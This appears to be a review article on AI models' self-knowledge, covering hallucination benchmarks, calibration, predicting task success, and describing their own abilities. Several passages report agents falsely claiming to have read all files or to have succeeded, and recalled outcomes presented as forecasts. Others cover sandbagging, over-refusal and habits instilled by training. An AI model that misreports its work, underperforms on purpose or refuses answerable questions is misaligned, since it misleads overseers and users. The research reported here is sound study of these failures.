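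Part of the 57% for Fable 5.2 may arise in this way. But in the year or so between Claude 4.1 Opus and Fable 5.2, wrong answers from Anthropic's best-scoring model fell from 31 to 12 per hundred questions, while the hallucination rate did not fall. The newer model therefore gives fewer wrong answers mainly because it knows more. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the same explanation in June for the lead of an earlier version, Fable 5. Fable 5's scores came partly from Claude Opus 4.8, which answered the questions that Anthropic's safety filter flagged. This happened in about 8% of tasks across Artificial Analysis's main set of tests.

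In December 2026 Artificial Analysis reported hallucination rates of 4% each for Google's latest models, two versions of Gemini 4 called Carbon and Argon. At that rate, they gave at most four wrong answers per hundred questions, a third of Fable 5.2's number. Both still scored below Fable 5.2 on the index, so they answered no more than about 65% of the questions correctly. Someone who can look up whatever a model declines to answer might well prefer the model that makes fewer errors.

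Models can also decline to answer too often. In September, according to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. It has about a billion parameters, so it can hold comparatively few facts. A small model can reach such a rate by refusing nearly every question, so the rate is hard to interpret without the model's accuracy. In the same results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 44 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 43. Fable was more accurate, so Astra must have made fewer errors.

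A model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it knows which questions it can answer. Jackson and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that anyone can download, had a better index than Kimi K2 Thinking, a newer open model that did better on most other tests. Developers' own figures are hard to compare. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the technical document released with the model, includes an internal hallucination test, but two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the card does not always explain its evaluations properly.

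### A faulty question or a hard one

"I don't know" can mean that the question has no definite answer, or that it has one the model cannot find. A user would reword the question in the first case and look up the answer in the second. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell the two apart. Its benchmark, UA-Bench, draws more than 3,500 questions from six existing datasets. Some have definite answers but are hard without tools, such as olympiad mathematics and questions that require combining several obscure facts. Others are unanswerable, including school maths problems with a necessary number removed.

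A model could answer, reply "Data Uncertain" if the question was flawed, or reply "Model Uncertain" if the question was answerable but beyond its ability. "Model Uncertain" was correct for any answerable question that the particular model failed to answer, so the correct labels varied by model. Ren and colleagues scored each label with F1, which combines the share of questions deserving the label that received it with the share of the label's uses that were correct. A perfect score is 100.

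Most of the 18 models were better at flagging faulty questions than at flagging their own limits. On questions that mainly required knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 for faulty questions and 29 for its own limits. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, scored 70 and 4. Claude Sonnet 4 did best overall on mathematics, with 83 and 87, although several models solved more of the problems.

Models made errors in both directions when explaining why they could not answer a question. One problem gave the rate at which Marissa makes chocolates as a fraction of Ruiz's rate, but gave neither rate in pounds, so it had no definite answer. Models often introduced algebraic symbols for the missing amounts and then attributed the failure to their own inability to work them out. Another question, about which joke someone had removed from Wikipedia's article on dragons on a leap day before 2008, has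 a definite answer, but models that did not know it often called the question vague.

Five Qwen3 models came in two versions, one of which wrote out long reasoning by default. In mathematics, the reasoning version was worse at recognising its own limits in all five pairs. For the largest model, the score was 85 without default reasoning and 0 with it, even though the reasoning version solved slightly more problems. Ren and colleagues suggest that training on solvable problems makes such models strongly expect a solution, so when they fail to find one, they conclude that the question is flawed. But on knowledge questions, three of the five reasoning versions did better than their counterparts, so written reasoning does not always harm this ability.

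These scores do not always distinguish self-knowledge from caution. If a model declines a question it could have answered, UA-Bench counts this as a failure to answer, and so treats "Model Uncertain" as the correct label. GPT-4o scored 67 for recognising its limits on knowledge questions, while the smaller GPT-4o mini scored only 30 but got more of the answers right. Ren and colleagues also found that models got more knowledge questions right when the prompt forced them to answer, so the models must have been able to answer some of the questions they had declined.

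### Facts with dates

A model's knowledge also stops at a certain date, because its training text ends there. This matters when testing a model's forecasting on past events, since "forecasting" an outcome it has already read about doesn't show that it can forecast. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell which outcomes they already know. The researchers collected 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, including monthly inflation figures, share prices and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions.

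For each numerical fact, a model first chose among four values. In a separate prompt, each value appeared twice, once with "I know this value" and once with an admission that it was a guess. The researchers measured knowledge only on facts where the previous month's figure would be wrong, and weighted the interest-rate decisions so that always choosing "unchanged" would give no advantage. Guessing would then score about 27%.

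| Model | Chose the right value | Claimed to know | Right when it claimed to know | Right when it said it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

The four larger models' claims were informative, since each model was more accurate on the facts it claimed to know than on the rest. But GPT-5 often claimed not to know facts that it could identify. For example, it said that it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then gave the correct price, 55.51, as a guess. Across all share prices, it chose the right value 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5%. The smallest model in the table overstated its knowledge, claiming to know 71% of the facts while doing little better than chance.

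GPT-5's caution is partly defensible. Picking the right value from four is easier than recalling it, and someone with a 61% chance of being right might reasonably decline to say "I know". The percentages of right values and of claims to know also come from slightly different sets of questions. But whatever the reason for the caution, a researcher who tested forecasts using only the facts GPT-5 did not claim to know would still be testing it on many outcomes it could recognise.

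GPT-5 located the end of its knowledge much more accurately than Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-5's accuracy dropped after the third quarter of 2024. It stopped claiming to know things in the same quarter and denied knowing practically anything later. Llama's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it kept claiming to know things for seven more quarters, until early 2023. Meta, its developer, says the training data ends in December 2023. When Qian and colleagues changed the rule for deciding where knowledge ends, Llama's gap stayed similar, but GPT-4o's grew from one quarter to six, so the GPT-4o estimate is less reliable.

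Instructions affected how often GPT-5 claimed to know an outcome much more than they affected its accuracy. When the prompt set the date to the month before the event and asked for a prediction, GPT-5 claimed to already know the outcome in 1% of answers, down from 39%, while its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. The model was still using what it had read, but presented it as a forecast.

All these models are older than the current ones. GPT-5 claimed to know too little here but answered too readily in the first set of AA-Omniscience results, so it did not apply the same level of caution to every factual question. The two tests used different questions, answer formats and penalties for error. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) attributes part of the disagreement in this field to such differences in method.

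A related problem arises when facts change. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reports putting 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed policy changes. A model's training text may not indicate that an answer it learned is no longer correct.

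### Good averages, bad pockets

*The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) examined individual answers from eight models in April 2026 to find weaknesses that an overall score hides. On one set of 24 questions, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest correlation between its confidence and whether it was right, at 0.55, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.54.

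On another set of 12 short factual questions, with confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 100 for eleven answers and 95 for the other. The automatic marker failed four answers, but two of them were correct. It rejected "Lord Ismay" because the reference answer was "Hastings Ismay", and it rejected a physicist's name because of an added middle initial. The other two were real errors, about the number of letters in the Hawaiian alphabet and the year in which the Ottoman Empire recognised Greek independence, and the model had given both a confidence of 100. A company that sent only answers below 80% confidence to a human checker would have missed both errors.

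Three other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, gave the same number for all 12 questions. Sonnet 4.6's confidence remained useful, averaging 92 on the answers marked right and 79 on those marked wrong. With so few questions, these differences between models are only suggestive, and the range for Flash's correlation is 0.14 to 0.80. The two sets also used different scales, which may have caused some of Flash's collapse. Flash still gave 100 for every question, which its good result on the other set did not suggest.

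### People on the same questions

Oliveira also gave a selection of the questions to 69 people, most of them graduates who used AI every day. The correlation between their confidence and their success was about 0.2, within the models' range of 0.12 to 0.55, so human performance is not an especially high standard on questions like these.

In *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (2024), Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie asked people, ChatGPT and Bard (Google's chatbot at the time) to predict the results of American football games. ChatGPT was well calibrated, people were slightly underconfident and Bard leaned towards overconfidence. Confidence barely helped to tell good predictions from bad ones. The groups scored between 0.05 and 0.24 on a scale where 0 means no relationship between confidence and accuracy and 1 means a perfect one. People and machines did not differ reliably on this measure.

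People and models did differ when the researchers asked them to estimate their scores both before and after a round of questions. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes the later journal version of the study, which also included a drawing game similar to Pictionary. Both people and models tended to overestimate their scores beforehand, and their success rates were fairly similar. Afterwards, only the people lowered their estimates, though the models tested were from 2023 and 2024. A person who had predicted 18 right answers and got 15 would typically revise the estimate to about 16.

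People also tend to be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* reports that the confidence of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B varied less with difficulty than people's does. When a prompt told a model to answer as an expert or a layperson, or as someone of a particular age, race or gender, its stated confidence shifted in line with stereotypes, but its accuracy stayed the same.

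## Can models predict which tasks they will complete?

Many tasks take far more steps than answering a factual question, and a mistake at any step can spoil the result. Wrong predictions also waste more time, because an agent may work for hours on a task it can't complete before anyone notices.

### Short tasks, judged in advance

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) describes three experiments, initially run on models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. The simplest used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python programming tasks. A model read each task and estimated, as a percentage, its chance of solving it in one attempt. In the prompt, the researchers told the model not to solve the task yet and warned that a later failure would have very serious consequences. The model then attempted the task in a separate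 session. The researchers turned reasoning off so that no model could write out a solution before estimating its chance.

Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would not, as measured by AUROC. More capable models were not generally better at predicting their own success. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as ability rose, and AUROC appeared to improve too, but the Llama and GPT models showed neither trend. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

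### When failure costs money

An overconfident estimate does harm only if someone acts on it. In the second experiment, each model played a software contractor who received nine offers in a row, each for one BigCodeBench task. For every offer, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. The model could see earlier contracts and their results in the conversation and was urged to learn from them.

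The tasks came from 271 that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. Nine contracts of two kinds can come in 2⁹ = 512 different orders, and every model went through all 512, so half of the contracts were within its ability. (GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later and got a slightly adjusted set.) A model that accepts everything or declines everything breaks even on average, while a perfect judge earns an average of 50 cents per offer.

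GPT-4.1's confidence and acceptance rate barely changed as it saw its results over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, which raised its profit. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, the ideal rate. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved a good deal, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. No model's average estimate of its chance of success fell to 50%, even though each could complete only half of the contracts.

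Sonnet 3.5 earned more without getting any better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. This can happen with a model like Model B from the earlier example, which gave 95% to its right answers and 75% to its wrong ones. Model B would break even here if it accepted every task it rated above 50%, and would earn the maximum if it accepted only those it rated at least 90%. Real estimates are much noisier, but a model with some ability to rank tasks can still earn more just by requiring a higher estimate before it accepts one.

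Barkan and colleagues concluded that the models' decisions were roughly rational, given estimates that were too high. To test this, they grouped each model's decisions by its profit so far and looked for a cut-off in each group, a confidence level above which the model accepted and below which it declined. Nearly all the decisions fitted such a cut-off. The researchers then used the cut-offs to work out how much each model seemed to value money. A rational agent whose confidence is exactly at the cut-off, p, is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

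p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

where w is the agent's profit so far and u(w) is the value it places on having that profit. The scale is arbitrary, so u(0) can be 0 and u(1) can be 1. If the cut-off at zero profit is 70%, then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × u(−1) = 0, and u(−1) is about −2.3. Losing a dollar would then count 2.3 times as much as winning one. By this measure, every model was averse to risk. This explains why a small drop in confidence could lead to a large drop in the number of contracts a model accepted.

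The consistent cut-offs are stronger evidence of rationality than the valuation of money, which could hardly have failed the test because the equation makes more money worth more for any cut-off between 0% and 100%. A high cut-off may reflect something other than fear of loss, since a model that keeps estimating an 80% chance of success but loses half its contracts may have started to discount its own estimates. The models also gave the estimate and the decision in the same short reply, which makes it easy to keep the two consistent.

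Another limitation is that the experiment left out every task that some of the original models could solve and others couldn't, so a model could do well by recognizing what is hard for models in general.

Overconfidence has some advantages for safety. A failed step in a cyberattack can expose the attacker, so a model that can predict which steps it will fail is more useful to criminals. Barkan and colleagues also consider sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test. Suppose a model aims to score 50% by trying its best on half of the questions, expecting to get them all right, and failing the rest on purpose. If it gets only 60% of the first half right, its score is 30%, and testers may notice that something is wrong. The researchers warn that calibration could improve quickly in later models, which would remove this protection.

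### Confidence during a long task

The third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported fault in a real software project. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models worked on 499 of them, with up to 70 tool calls (running a command or a piece of code) per task. Each model estimated its chance of solving the task after every call and again after submitting its solution. The models were told to try their best, but that the accuracy of their estimates was what counted. Reasoning was left on because these tasks were long enough to allow it.

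Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task, but the estimates mostly did not improve. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Discrimination was significantly better after the task than at the first step in only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI.

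The Sonnet models' discrimination improved early on and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, which at first set those tasks apart, but it also rose gradually on tasks they would fail, until it was similar for both groups. Discrimination recovered in several of these models when the final prompt asked them to judge their submitted work. The reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse, although the researchers had expected training in reasoning to encourage models to notice mistakes and change their approach.

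### Reviewing a finished solution

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on harder tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the same 100 tasks, chosen at random from SWE-bench Pro, where a solution changes an average of 107 lines across four files. A second agent, built on the same model, then estimated the chance of success. It could read files but not run code or tests.

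For the in-advance estimate, this second agent saw only the task and the original project. For the after-the-fact estimate, it also saw the finished solution. In a variant, it was told to look for bugs before giving a number. The table's averages for the in-advance and bug-hunting estimates are calculated from the published gaps between estimates and results, so they may be off by a point.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
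|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate in advance | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate on review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a bug hunt | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC in advance | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC on review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a bug hunt | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All the estimates were far too high. Predicting each model's average success rate every time would have produced Brier scores of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The agents' best scores were worse, at 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

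Asking several models wouldn't have helped much. In 87% of cases, all three agreed in advance on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Favouring their own work wasn't the main problem either. On a subset of 25 tasks, GPT rated its own solutions 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's solutions higher than its own, by 19 points.

Surprisingly, seeing the solution didn't make the estimates more informative. For all three models, AUROC was slightly higher in advance than on review, but the differences are small compared with the uncertainty. For GPT, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 in advance and from 0.46 to 0.70 on review. For Claude, the intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, no single comparison is statistically significant.

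Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that all three comparisons favour the in-advance estimate. If neither kind of estimate were better, this would happen by chance about one time in eight. The chance is somewhat higher here because the three models worked on the same tasks. The safest conclusion is that the solution added much less information than one would expect.

One possible reason is that a solution can look convincing without being right. In one task, a GPT agent had to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the attempt, it noted that the solution depended on knowing the exact name of an internal option and estimated a 45% chance of success. On review, the code looked sensible and the estimate rose to 82%, but the solution failed.

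Agents also judged unfinished work a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Their estimates of success fell as the work went on, in 71% of cases for GPT and 97% for Claude. Claude's average fell from 58% to 17%, below its true success rate. Confidence fell about as far in successful attempts as in failed ones, and slightly further in successful ones for Claude, so the drop was little help in predicting the outcome. Only Gemini's AUROC improved, from 0.49 to 0.64.

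In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked. They were judging their own work in progress, whereas Kaddour's agents read a record of another agent's work and were prompted to look for signs of confusion. That difference may explain the opposite trends, though the tasks and models differed too. In both studies, confidence changed more with the amount of work done than with its quality. Judging a particular attempt also seems hard in itself. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent on the real outcomes of its tasks. The agent learned to recognise tasks it would fail, but had more trouble telling its good attempts at a task from its bad ones.

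### Why looking for bugs helped

Telling reviewers to look for bugs reduced overconfidence for all three models. The reviewers might have lowered their estimates regardless of whether a solution worked, which improves calibration whenever estimates are too high. Or they might have found real faults, in which case their estimates should have fallen further for broken solutions than for working ones.

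The bug hunt lowered GPT's estimates by almost the same amount for working solutions (11 points) as for broken ones (12 points). Subtracting a fixed amount from the estimates in the ordinary reviews would have had much the same effect, without a second review that cost more than twice as much. Kaddour and colleagues found that a standard statistical correction did better still, bringing the ECE down to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug hunt. The correction mostly moved every estimate close to 35%, because GPT's ordinary reviews barely distinguished working solutions from broken ones.

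The bug hunt may have added information for the other two models. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for broken solutions and 5 for working ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8, but neither difference is statistically significant. Some individual cases are convincing. One solution made a one-line change to OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The ordinary reviewer judged that the change matched the surrounding code and gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the new data, found that a later step would drop it, and gave the solution a 25% chance. The solution failed. A larger study is needed to show how often reviewers make such discoveries.

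### Knowing a limit and acting on it

A model that judges its limits correctly must still act on that judgment. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested both abilities in 16 models from eight developers, using eight experiments arranged in four levels. One experiment used 5,000 questions to measure how well each model did in eight subject areas.

Another tested whether models could predict their results on tasks that combine two domains. Wang used 112 tasks, covering all 28 possible pairs. Every model's average confidence was above 73%, while none got more than 54% of the tasks right. To find out how much of the error came from combining domains, Wang calculated

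compositional calibration error = average of (error on the combined task − error in its main domain alone)

where "error" is the gap between predicted and actual accuracy. A score of zero would mean that combining domains made predictions no worse. The scores ran from 0.43 to 0.76. An earlier round, with about 25 tasks and 15 models, gave scores from 0.50 to 0.94.

Models may be overconfident partly because they rate a whole task as they would rate one of its parts. If a model has a 70% chance of getting each of two unrelated parts right, its chance of getting both right is only 49%, so a rating of 70% for the whole task would be 21 points too high. Even the best score in MIRROR is about twice that, so the models must have made other mistakes as well.

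To test whether models' actions reflect their knowledge, Wang gave them 597 tasks, each with two parts from different domains. Wang counted a domain as weak for a model if the model's earlier accuracy there was below its own median. In a weak domain, a sensible agent would often use a tool or pass the work to a person. A confident failure means the model went ahead by itself and got the answer wrong. The table shows how often this happened in weak domains.

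| Who decided, and with what information | Confident failures |
|---|---|
| The model, with no information about itself | 0.600 |
| The model, with its own scores in each domain | 0.605 |
| The model, with its scores and instructions for using them | 0.514 |
| An outside rule, based on the scores | 0.143 |

Telling models their own scores made no significant difference. Adding instructions helped somewhat, and taking the decision away from the model helped most. Wang concludes that the models' main weakness is control rather than monitoring, and that developers should rely on outside rules instead of trying to improve self-knowledge.

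Much of the drop to 0.143 follows from the definition, though. A model can't fail confidently in a weak domain if the rule stops it from answering there. A rule that passed every question to a person would reduce the rate to zero without any judgment of what the model could answer. Wang reports that the model would have got 61% of the parts the rule handed off wrong and 39% right. The benefit therefore depends on how accurate the replacement is. When the replacement was right about half the time, overall success rose from 37% to 48%. Wang calculates that if it were right 80% of the time, the gain would be 25 points instead of 10.

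Wang also compared the rule with methods that judge each question separately, such as passing on those where the model is least confident. When these methods passed on the same share of work as the rule, they left confident failures at 30% to 32%, while the rule eliminated them. But the comparison counts only failures in weak domains, and all the work the rule passes on comes from those domains.

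Another limitation is that most of the models were open ones that were already old when Wang published the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only leading proprietary model. Twenty people who did the same tasks had no confident failures, but they had answered nearly all the initial questions correctly, so they had hardly any weak domains where they needed to be careful.

MIRROR's results seem to contradict those of the contract experiment, in which models acted consistently on their own estimates. But the contracts stated the penalty for failure, and the models wrote down their chance of success just before deciding. In MIRROR, models that saw only their scores had no guidance on when to hand work over, and they became more careful once the prompt included some. A model may act on a limit if the prompt includes it just as the model decides, but ignore it while working on a task. *Calibrated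 Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) cites evidence that models can ignore their limits during tasks, including a study in which the confidence models stated outside a task failed to predict their behaviour during it. In another cited study, researchers could tell from models' internal activity whether a task needed a tool, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, but the models often didn't act on that information.

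Other tests also show agents continuing when they should stop. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs tasks that an agent should carry out with versions in which it should hold back. On average, agents handled 81% of the first kind correctly and 59% of the second. Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap, with 92% and 44%. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better at holding back (79%) than at acting (77%). Holding back can be right for reasons other than a lack of ability, so these figures measure agents' control over their actions more than their judgment of their own abilities.

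*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had agents predict at each step how much more of their budget they would need, and warn the user if they were unlikely to finish. All five leading agents were too optimistic and kept spending on tasks they were likely to fail. More capable agents were only slightly better at these predictions (a correlation of about 0.35).

Agents' final reports can be misleading as well. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), twelve models had to review every file in a set, and in 68% of runs they left some unread. In four fifths of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. Agents that made the false claim missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. An agent can check which files it opened by looking at its record, without any subtle judgement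 of its own abilities. The agents that didn't disclose the gap either didn't check or didn't report what they found.

### Does the overconfidence persist in newer models?

Most studies of models released since mid-2026 still find overconfidence, though its size varies widely with the model and the difficulty of the task. The hardest test is in mathematics, where models now solve problems that had been open for decades. In August, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, told GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave each one a probability, then spent about three weeks trying to solve them. The researchers removed problems that were faulty or already solved, which left 87. The model had predicted an average success rate of 62% on these, or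 about 54 solutions, but it solved nine (10%).

The way the model chose its problems probably widened the gap. It kept only those it rated at 50% or more, which favored problems whose difficulty it had underestimated. Even a forecaster who was right on average could look overconfident on such a list, so the result doesn't show how the model would rate problems that someone else picked. Khaitan and colleagues observed that the model often mistook a promising way to simplify a problem for a nearly finished proof.

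The probabilities were still useful for choosing what to work on, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, and five of the other 70. These numbers are small, and some of the solved problems were closely related, so the advantage could be smaller or larger than it looks.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) repeats Barkan and colleagues' in-advance test on tasks that an agent does by typing commands. The researchers compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models, with two models small enough to run on a personal computer. Each predicted rate below is the success rate plus the published overconfidence.

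| Model | Easier set: predicted | Easier set: solved | Harder set: predicted | Harder set: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |

GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident, mainly because it solved more tasks. On the easier set, the models' predictions were within nine points of one another, while their success rates differed by up to 31 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, close to its estimate, while Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32.

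GLM-5.2 did judge finished work better than Qwen3.5-9B. For each task in the easier set, each model picked the most promising of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3.5-9B picked a working solution 54% of the time and GLM-5.2 did so 65% of the time, compared with 42% for random choice and 85% for a perfect judge.

Models are also overconfident on tasks that involve controlling a robot or another physical agent. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), eight recent models started out expecting almost complete success. They lowered their forecasts as they worked but were still too optimistic at the end. This is better than what Barkan and colleagues saw in the Sonnet models, whose overconfidence grew. *CodeActionBench* (2026) recorded what agents claimed after trying to make a robot handle objects. GPT-6 Astra wrongly claimed success in 15% of its failed attempts. Claude Opus 5 did so in 34% or 27%, depending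 on the software that connected it to the robot. Astra also correctly reported 54 of its 55 successes, so its claims were quite informative.

The clearest exception to overconfidence also comes from Opus 5. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) had agents rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code, then guess their score out of 100 on hidden tests. The older models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, sometimes guessing a score in the mid-90s when the true score was below 50. Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points.

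That may not be a sign of better judgement, because Opus 5 scored about 97 on average, which left almost no room to guess too high. On the programming language PHP, one of Opus 5's rare bad results, it and Sol both guessed scores of around 70, but their true scores were 7 and 14.5. The guesses reflected that the work had gone worse than usual, but not that it had almost completely failed.

The optimism doesn't always extend to how long a task will take. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to forecast their times on 222 tasks, 83% of Sol's forecasts were too long, as were 66% of GPT-6 Astra's and 63% of Claude Fable 5.1's. All three had a median forecast of 15 minutes, but the median task took between 6 and 13 minutes, depending on the model. People, by contrast, tend to underestimate how long their own work will take.

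## Do models have an accurate picture of their own abilities?

Someone choosing a model for a job may want a general description of its abilities, such as that it is good at law but poor at reading charts, or about as capable as a competing model. To describe itself accurately in this way, a model needs what Liu and colleagues call metacognitive knowledge, an awareness of its own abilities in general.

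### Identity and overall strength

Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which AI model they thought they were. Variengien left out the system prompt (text that the developer places before the conversation), which usually contains the answer in chat products. Each model could give several weighted guesses, and the weights did not have to add up to one. The models identified with the right family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but did not know their tier (Haiku, Sonnet or Opus) or their version (Opus 5 or Opus 5.5).

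A model may never have had the chance to learn its name, since a company can choose it after training ends, but its abilities come from training. Variengien also had models estimate their score on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Recent models underestimated their scores. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much weaker Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores.

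Models barely changed their estimates when they could search the web and write code to test themselves. Most of the changes occurred because a model inferred when its training text ended, and from this that it must be some model released later. That inference is reasonable, but it uses no evidence about what the model can do.

Variengien calls all this "quick experimental results", and the index is hard to use for self-estimates. A model must know what other models score to estimate its own place on the scale, but its training text ends before the newest scores appear. Fable and Haiku might have given similar estimates because both placed themselves near the best scores in their training text. Asking a model what percentage of its answers are correct avoids this problem because the estimate doesn't depend on other models' scores.

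### Strengths and weaknesses

Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, collected such percentages from 33 models that process both images and text. Of these, 27 were open models with 2 to 31 billion parameters, and six were proprietary. The researchers sorted 12,855 questions from existing tests into 13 kinds of visual task, such as counting objects or reading values off a chart. Before a model answered any of the questions, they gave it a one-sentence definition and two examples of each kind and asked it to estimate how many of 100 new questions of that kind it would get right. They scored the estimates on the 11 kinds that ranked the models reliably.

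Of the 26 open models that followed the answer format, 23 overestimated their accuracy. On average they predicted 84% and achieved 72%. The strongest proprietary models underestimated their accuracy, Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18. GPT-6.1 Terra's overall prediction of 86% was close to the 87% it achieved because its errors on different skills cancelled out. For example, it predicted its lowest accuracy on finding small details in large images, where it achieved 94%.

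The open models could barely predict which skills they were weak at. GLM-4.6V-Flash, a typical case, predicted 80% for spatial relations and 82% for visual mathematics but scored 88% and 52%. When Kim and Moon compared the skills in pairs, the models' predictions identified the harder one 52% of the time, which is about chance. The other models' average accuracy identified it 94% of the time, so models missed even the weaknesses that nearly all of them share. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the only proprietary model whose predictions beat the other models' average (85% against 70%). Yet when the researchers asked it directly which of two skills it was better at, it was right only 49% of the time.

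Models also misjudged what makes an image difficult. Most open models predicted nearly the same accuracy for counting 21 to 50 objects as for counting one to three. They overestimated the difficulty of blurred images, often predicting a score near zero, although guessing on multiple-choice questions would have scored higher.

These errors would matter to a company that sends a model's weakest kinds of work to a stronger system. On a scale where a random order scores 0 and the ideal order scores 1, ranking the kinds of work by the open models' predictions scored 0.02, compared with 0.84 for ranking them by the other models' average accuracy.

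Weak and strong text models differ in a similar way. In *LADDER*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models estimate their accuracy in 20 exam subjects. The estimates below combine each model's accuracy with its published average error, so they may be off by a few points.

| Model | Actual accuracy | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75% | 80% |
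| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 93% | 25% |

Among the three GPT models, accuracy rises by 18 points from the weakest to the strongest, but their estimates of their own accuracy rise by only seven. The pattern is partly arithmetic, since a model that gets 93% right can overestimate its accuracy by at most seven points. That does not explain why Opus 4.7's estimate was about 22 points too low. Not all strong models underrate themselves that much. GLM-5 got 96% right, and its estimate was only about three points too low. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimate was so far off that it may reflect a misunderstanding of the question.

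Four of the 18 models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave estimates that were less accurate than a guess of 50% for every subject. Yin and colleagues also tested whether a model's estimates for each subject helped to predict its later answers. The estimates did better than a single figure for the model's overall accuracy in only one of six set-ups.

### Habits that models can describe

These failures seem to conflict with a well-known 2025 result. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues gave models extra training that instilled a habit without ever describing it, and the models could then describe the habit. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites the example of a model that was trained on insecure code and can state, "The code I write is insecure."

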